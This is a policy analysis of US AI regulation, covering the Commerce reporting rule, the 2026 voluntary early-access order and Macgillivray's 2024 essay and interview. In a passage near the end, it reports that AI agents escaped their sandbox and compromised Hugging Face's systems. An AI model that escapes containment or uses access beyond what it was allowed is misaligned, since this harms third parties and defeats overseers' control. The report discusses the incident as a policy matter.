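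The Commerce Department explained its legal basis for requiring reports in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. The Defense Production Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can support national defense, which the act defines broadly enough to include homeland security. Commerce argued that makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need the most capable models to stay competitive. It said the government therefore had to know which companies were building such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce also asked about biological weapons and self-replication because the government had to prepare for enemies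 who used the models themselves.

I think the reply works fairly well for what the order actually did, which was to collect information.

The act's information powers explicitly cover industry studies, which could naturally include a study of the security of a model that the military might use. The argument is weaker for models with no planned military use, since almost any important technology could matter to defense someday. These powers would also have been a poor basis for stronger rules, because they let the government ask for test results but not order tests or block a release. The order ended before any court had settled the question.

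### The end of the reporting duty

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies that were developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The reporting duty therefore took effect at least once. The answers were confidential, so the public cannot use them to tell whether the companies had kept their July 2023 commitments.

The proposed rule of September 2024 would have required companies to report every quarter on what they had done in that quarter and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to confirm seven quarters in a row that nothing had changed before it could stop reporting. Commerce invited comments until 11 October but never finalized the rule.

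Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration later wrote in the *2025 AI Action Plan* that Biden's order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is accurate because the order itself asked developers for reports but did not restrict what they could release.

Some testing continued by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI had separately agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the results.

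### Voluntary early access in 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject when models became very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched its capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order in May but postponed the ceremony hours beforehand, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some people involved wanted mandatory testing. David Sacks, an influential adviser who had left the White House, secured a voluntary system and a shorter testing period, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

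*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

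This approach avoids the main weakness of the 2023 threshold because a model that finds security flaws exceptionally well can qualify however little computation its developer used. The government can also examine the model itself, whereas Biden's order required only reports about it. But developers can decline to take part, and the tests concern cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not qualify.

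The Congressional Research Service pointed to that last problem in July 2026 and added that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that the administration had used compulsion in another case, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

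## Macgillivray's own account and arguments in 2024

On 29 May 2024, almost a year after leaving the White House, Macgillivray published an essay on AI policy on Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Lawfare released an interview about it on 23 July, *AI Policy Under Technological Uncertainty, with Alex “amac” Macgillivray* (Rozenshtein, Perault and colleagues, 2024). Alan Rozenshtein is a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Matt Perault then directed a technology policy center at the University of North Carolina. The essay and interview are Macgillivray's fullest known public statements on AI policy since he left, and he spends far more of them on what the government should do next than on his own work at the White House.

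### What he discloses

In the essay, Macgillivray mentions his part in the commitments in a single clause, describing them as ones "that I worked on in government". He doesn't say which of the eight he worked on, whether he wrote any of the text or dealt with the companies, or how far the work had got by June 2023. He also discloses that he was "part of the team that wrote the Blueprint", which is slightly more direct than his March 2023 speech. He mentions the executive order once, in a list of recent policy activity, and claims no part in it. When Perault brings up the order in the interview, Macgillivray answers without mentioning it.

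His silence is weak evidence that he had no significant part in the order. He disclosed his connection to two White House projects in the same essay, so he would probably have disclosed a third. But he may not have meant the disclosures to be complete. For example, he assesses the budget office's guidance on federal use of AI without saying whether he helped plan it, although he was already discussing it in public in May 2023.

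He told Rozenshtein and Perault that by the later part of the Biden administration, the National Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council had their own people who were strong on technology. The chief technology officer's staff, he said, were "no longer the only people in the room" with that background and had to find ways to add to other people's work. If the White House developed the commitments this way, he was one of several contributors, which would fit what other sources report about Bruce Reed, Ben Buchanan and Anne Neuberger.

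### Two things nobody knew

Macgillivray said in the interview that people who discuss AI policy often talk past each other because they start from different guesses about the future and don't admit that they are guessing. He recalled asking an unnamed leader in the field why more computation would keep producing better models. The leader replied, roughly, that it always had, and asked why it would stop. Macgillivray didn't know either.

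The essay begins with the cost of building a leading model from scratch, which in 2024 was upwards of $100 million. Companies expected later models to cost billions and then tens of billions. If they were right, only a few organizations in a handful of countries would be able to build one. But a team had made a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. They took a basic model that anyone could download, trained it further on public conversations with a leading system, and claimed that the result performed not far below the leading systems of the time. If small groups could keep doing this, competitive models would be cheap and plentiful. So Macgillivray thought AI might spread as easily as encryption software, remain as restricted as nuclear weapons, or end up somewhere in between.

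Vicuna's $300 doesn't include the cost of the model its team started from or of the system whose conversations they used, so the two prices don't cover the same things. Macgillivray saw this difficulty and asked whether a system made this way could ever surpass the one it had learned from, and whether companies would keep releasing models for others to build on.

He was just as unsure how AI's abilities would develop. GPT-4 used an estimated 66 times as much computation as GPT-3, and he warned that a few more generations of such growth could require a large share of the world's computing power. (Three more such increases would multiply GPT-4's computation by about 300,000.) Developers might reach a limit, or they might find a better method, as they often had before. Individual skills were even harder to predict. Models had done no better than chance at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers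 until, with little warning, they became much better at it. He concluded that nobody could say whether the most hopeful or frightening abilities would arrive in the next models, several generations later, or never.

### What he thought followed for policy

Macgillivray argued that policy should not depend on only a few companies being able to build capable models, since nobody knew how many would. He objected to relying on the commitments for this reason. They were important, he wrote, but "in no way obviate the need for broader regulation". Even if the seven companies keep every promise they made at the White House, this does not affect developers that promised nothing, and there may be thousands of those if models are cheap. He made the same point about rules for choke points, the few places in the industry where a regulator can currently control supply.

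He also argued that governments should concentrate on harms that AI already causes, because those are certain. His examples were wrongful arrests, sexual images made without consent, and software that underestimated the health needs of Black patients. He wrote that governments should enforce existing laws against such harms and hold AI to a higher standard in areas such as policing, housing and insurance.

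In the interview, he connected this to his self-designed Princeton major in reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. He described an experiment in which people choose X if they know A has happened, and also if they know B has happened, but choose Y if they don't know which has happened. These people violate what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle. Macgillivray worried that policymakers would make the same mistake with AI. They would want a federal privacy law whether models turned out to be few and expensive or cheap and everywhere, yet they might put it off because they didn't know which to expect.

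This is a good argument for passing a privacy law but a weaker one for making present harms the main focus. A policy can be worth having in every scenario and still matter less than another that is vital in only one. Congress and regulators have limited time and staff, so they have to compare the size of each policy's benefits as well as their certainty.

### Fuel economy as a model

Macgillivray cited the American fuel-economy standards as an example of regulation that had worked under uncertainty. Congress created them in 1975 without knowing whether carmakers could meet them. It set targets but did not prescribe how to build a more efficient engine, leaving the Department of Transportation and the industry to work out how to reach them. The department also advised on what was realistic. Real-world fuel economy almost doubled between 1975 and 2022.

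For AI, he suggested that Congress set out specific rights that developers and users of AI systems must respect. An agency such as the Federal Trade Commission would enforce them, with more money and, where necessary, new powers. The agency would work with companies and others on detailed practices and benchmarks, and revise these as the technology changed. For example, Congress might give job applicants a right not to be rejected by a discriminatory system. The agency would decide how to test hiring tools for discrimination, and vendors would choose how to make their tools pass.

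The essay notes that the fuel economy standards came under political pressure and stagnated from 1985 to 2011, which is why Macgillivray told Rozenshtein that the example "has some problems." This is a serious weakness in a model for regulating AI, since the standards stagnated for 26 of the 47 years over which he measured their success. Fuel economy is also much easier to regulate. Everyone agrees on what a mile and a gallon are, but people disagree about when a hiring tool is unfair, and a developer may have to fail one statistical test of fairness to pass another. Still, the basic division of labor is sensible, because legislators are better placed to decide what people are owed than to choose a test for software that does not yet exist.

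The budget office's March 2024 guidance applied a similar approach inside the government. Macgillivray called it "a good start" but objected that it left out some significant government activities and systems, which he did not name. He also warned that its success would depend on how agencies carried it out.

### The interviewers' objections

Rozenshtein asked whether lawmakers should do nothing until they know what they are regulating. Macgillivray replied that copyright law and a patchwork of privacy laws already applied to AI, even if nobody was sure exactly how, so the choice was between the existing rules and better ones. His argument shows that waiting isn't neutral, but someone who has looked at the existing rules could still prefer them to whatever Congress might write in a hurry.

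Rozenshtein then suggested, as a compromise, that the government concentrate for now on collecting information and building expertise so that it could regulate well later. Macgillivray agreed that transparency and better ways to assess AI were necessary, partly so that officials could quickly tell which future they were in. But he didn't want this to delay action on problems they already understood. Neither man mentioned the executive order's reporting rules, which were an example of this approach.

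Perault, who now heads AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, worried about small companies. He had read federal guidance on generative AI that contained roughly 60 pages of tables, and he had "no idea" how a small team could follow it. The guidance was voluntary, but some in the industry expected it to become mandatory. Macgillivray said the answer depended on how much models cost to train. If a single training run costs billions, he said, compliance is "a very, very small rounding error", and the greater danger is that so few companies can compete, which is a problem for competition law. He conceded that if good models are cheap, regulating them well is a much bigger question. He suggested matching the burden to how a model was built or how much it affected people, so that nobody would pursue a student doing homework for an AI class.

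His first answer covers companies that build leading models, but the rights he proposed would also bind those who use AI. The cost of compliance would not be negligible for a six-person firm that sells tenant-screening software, even if it would be for the company that rents the firm its model. His suggestion that the burden should depend on a system's effects does not help this firm much either, because tenant screening greatly affects people's lives. A regulator could help by publishing a cheap standard test, but somebody would have to design it.

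Rozenshtein described two extreme positions on free speech. One treats AI as a product like a toaster, with no First Amendment protection, and the other treats all computer code as protected speech. Macgillivray rejected both and expected courts to decide case by case. He had long experience of the subject as Twitter's former general counsel, though he said he hadn't been a lawyer "in an awfully long time". He thought misinformation would be especially hard to regulate, and that people too often blame technology companies or Congress for inaction when the real obstacle is the Constitution. The First Amendment is less of an obstacle to much of what he proposed, such as a rule against discriminatory hiring, which mostly concerns what an employer does.

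The courts had created a more direct problem for his proposal. In June 2024, a month after the essay appeared, the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under a separate line of cases, agencies also need clear permission from Congress before they claim a major new power. Rozenshtein asked how agencies could work around this. Macgillivray offered no workaround. He said that the rulings were "really bad for agencies", which could no longer tell what standard a court would apply, and that they would make governing harder for either party.

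He had already given part of an answer in his essay by calling for Congress to grant new powers where needed. An agency with explicit authority to update AI rules is in a stronger position than one that relies on a vague older law. But the more precisely Congress defines that authority, the less room the agency has to respond to something Congress didn't foresee, and that flexibility was the main reason to involve an agency.

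### State laws without a federal one

Macgillivray welcomed experiments by the states and called it "awesome" that some had tried to turn the Blueprint into law. But he thought some tasks needed the federal government, including talks with other countries about how to regulate AI.

Congress has still not passed the broad federal law he wanted, and much of the argument since has been about whether to stop states from regulating AI. The news site Transformer reported that a second attempt in Congress to override state AI laws had failed by December 2025. The same month, its sources said that New York's governor wanted to replace the entire text of the RAISE Act, a state bill on advanced AI, with the wording of California's SB 53. Such copying can give companies fairly uniform rules without Congress, but it can't give the United States one position in international talks. The focus has also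 shifted, since both measures were aimed at developers of the most advanced models, while the state laws he praised had followed the Blueprint.

### What happened to capabilities and costs

AI capabilities rose faster after the essay than before it. *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into one capabilities index. The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Earlier kinds of model had gained 6 points a year. Macgillivray had expressed doubts about the trend but had not forecast a slowdown, and such a forecast would have been wrong within four months. He had also noted that AI researchers tend to find new methods when they reach the limits of old ones, and the reasoning models were a new method.

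The cost question is more complicated, because the price of using AI has fallen while the price of building the best models has risen. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to less than fivefold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

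These figures measure the cost of running a trained model. Macgillivray was asking about the cost of creating one, which has risen at the frontier. Five days after his essay, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that this cost had been growing two- to threefold a year and would pass $1 billion for the largest models by 2027. Epoch AI now puts the growth at 3.5-fold a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to track the most expensive training run to date, and finds that its cost grew only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have multiplied it by about 65 over that period. The estimates are hard to reconcile, but all show the cost rising.

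A single training run is also only part of the expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That includes more than training, but it gives an idea of how much a company needs to spend to stay among the leaders.

Both of Macgillivray's futures arrived, but for different models. Few companies can afford to build the best systems, while abilities that were recently at the frontier become cheap and widespread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. The economist Tabarrok (2026) adds in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that cheaper AI doesn't necessarily favor open models, because the leading companies' own models also get cheaper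 to run. People may therefore use AI everywhere and still get most of it from a few suppliers.

This supports his claim that rules for a few large developers are not enough, since others can soon offer similar abilities. It also suggests a use for such rules that he did not discuss. If home computers can run similarly capable models a year after the leading ones appear, testing the leading models gives the government about a year's warning.

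### Present harms or frontier risks first?

The falling price of AI makes the present harms he described more urgent. When a model can assess an application for a fraction of a cent, many more landlords, insurers and employers can afford to use one, including those who won't check it for errors. If a cheap older model wrongly rejects an applicant, safety tests on the next leading model would do little to help.

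But some risks that seemed speculative in 2024 have since become present harms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026). In one case, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine them, and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Macgillivray's rule that governments should act on known harms now covers such incidents. The rights he proposed mostly don't apply to them, because those rights protect people when somebody uses AI to make a decision about them, and an agent can escape before anyone uses it that way.

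The case for rules aimed at frontier risks also rests on how bad the worst outcomes could be. A court can order a landlord to compensate a rejected tenant, but no remedy would make up for an epidemic that a terrorist caused with a model's help. People can take this possibility seriously without believing it is likely or knowing when it might become real. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay published by LawAI, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock also start from uncertainty about where AI is going, but they want governments to prepare for "transformative AI", which would be far more powerful than the systems behind Macgillivray's examples.

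His own reasoning supports at least some rules of this kind. He wrote that regulation must not depend on a particular future ability, and a duty to test for dangerous abilities and report the results meets that condition. The government will learn of the abilities if they appear, and if they never do, companies will have filed some unnecessary reports at a cost he considered trivial next to a billion-dollar training run. He endorsed transparency and assessment in the interview, so he might well accept this.

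A policy can also address present problems and do almost nothing about frontier models. *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, from the Technology Policy Institute, made this criticism of the legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in spring 2026. The framework covered child safety online, fraud, copyright and the energy costs of data centers, but did not mention safety evaluations of frontier models. It differed from Macgillivray's proposals and would have overridden state laws of the kind he praised, but the criticism also applies to his essay, which names new bioweapons as a possible risk and proposes no specific measure against them.
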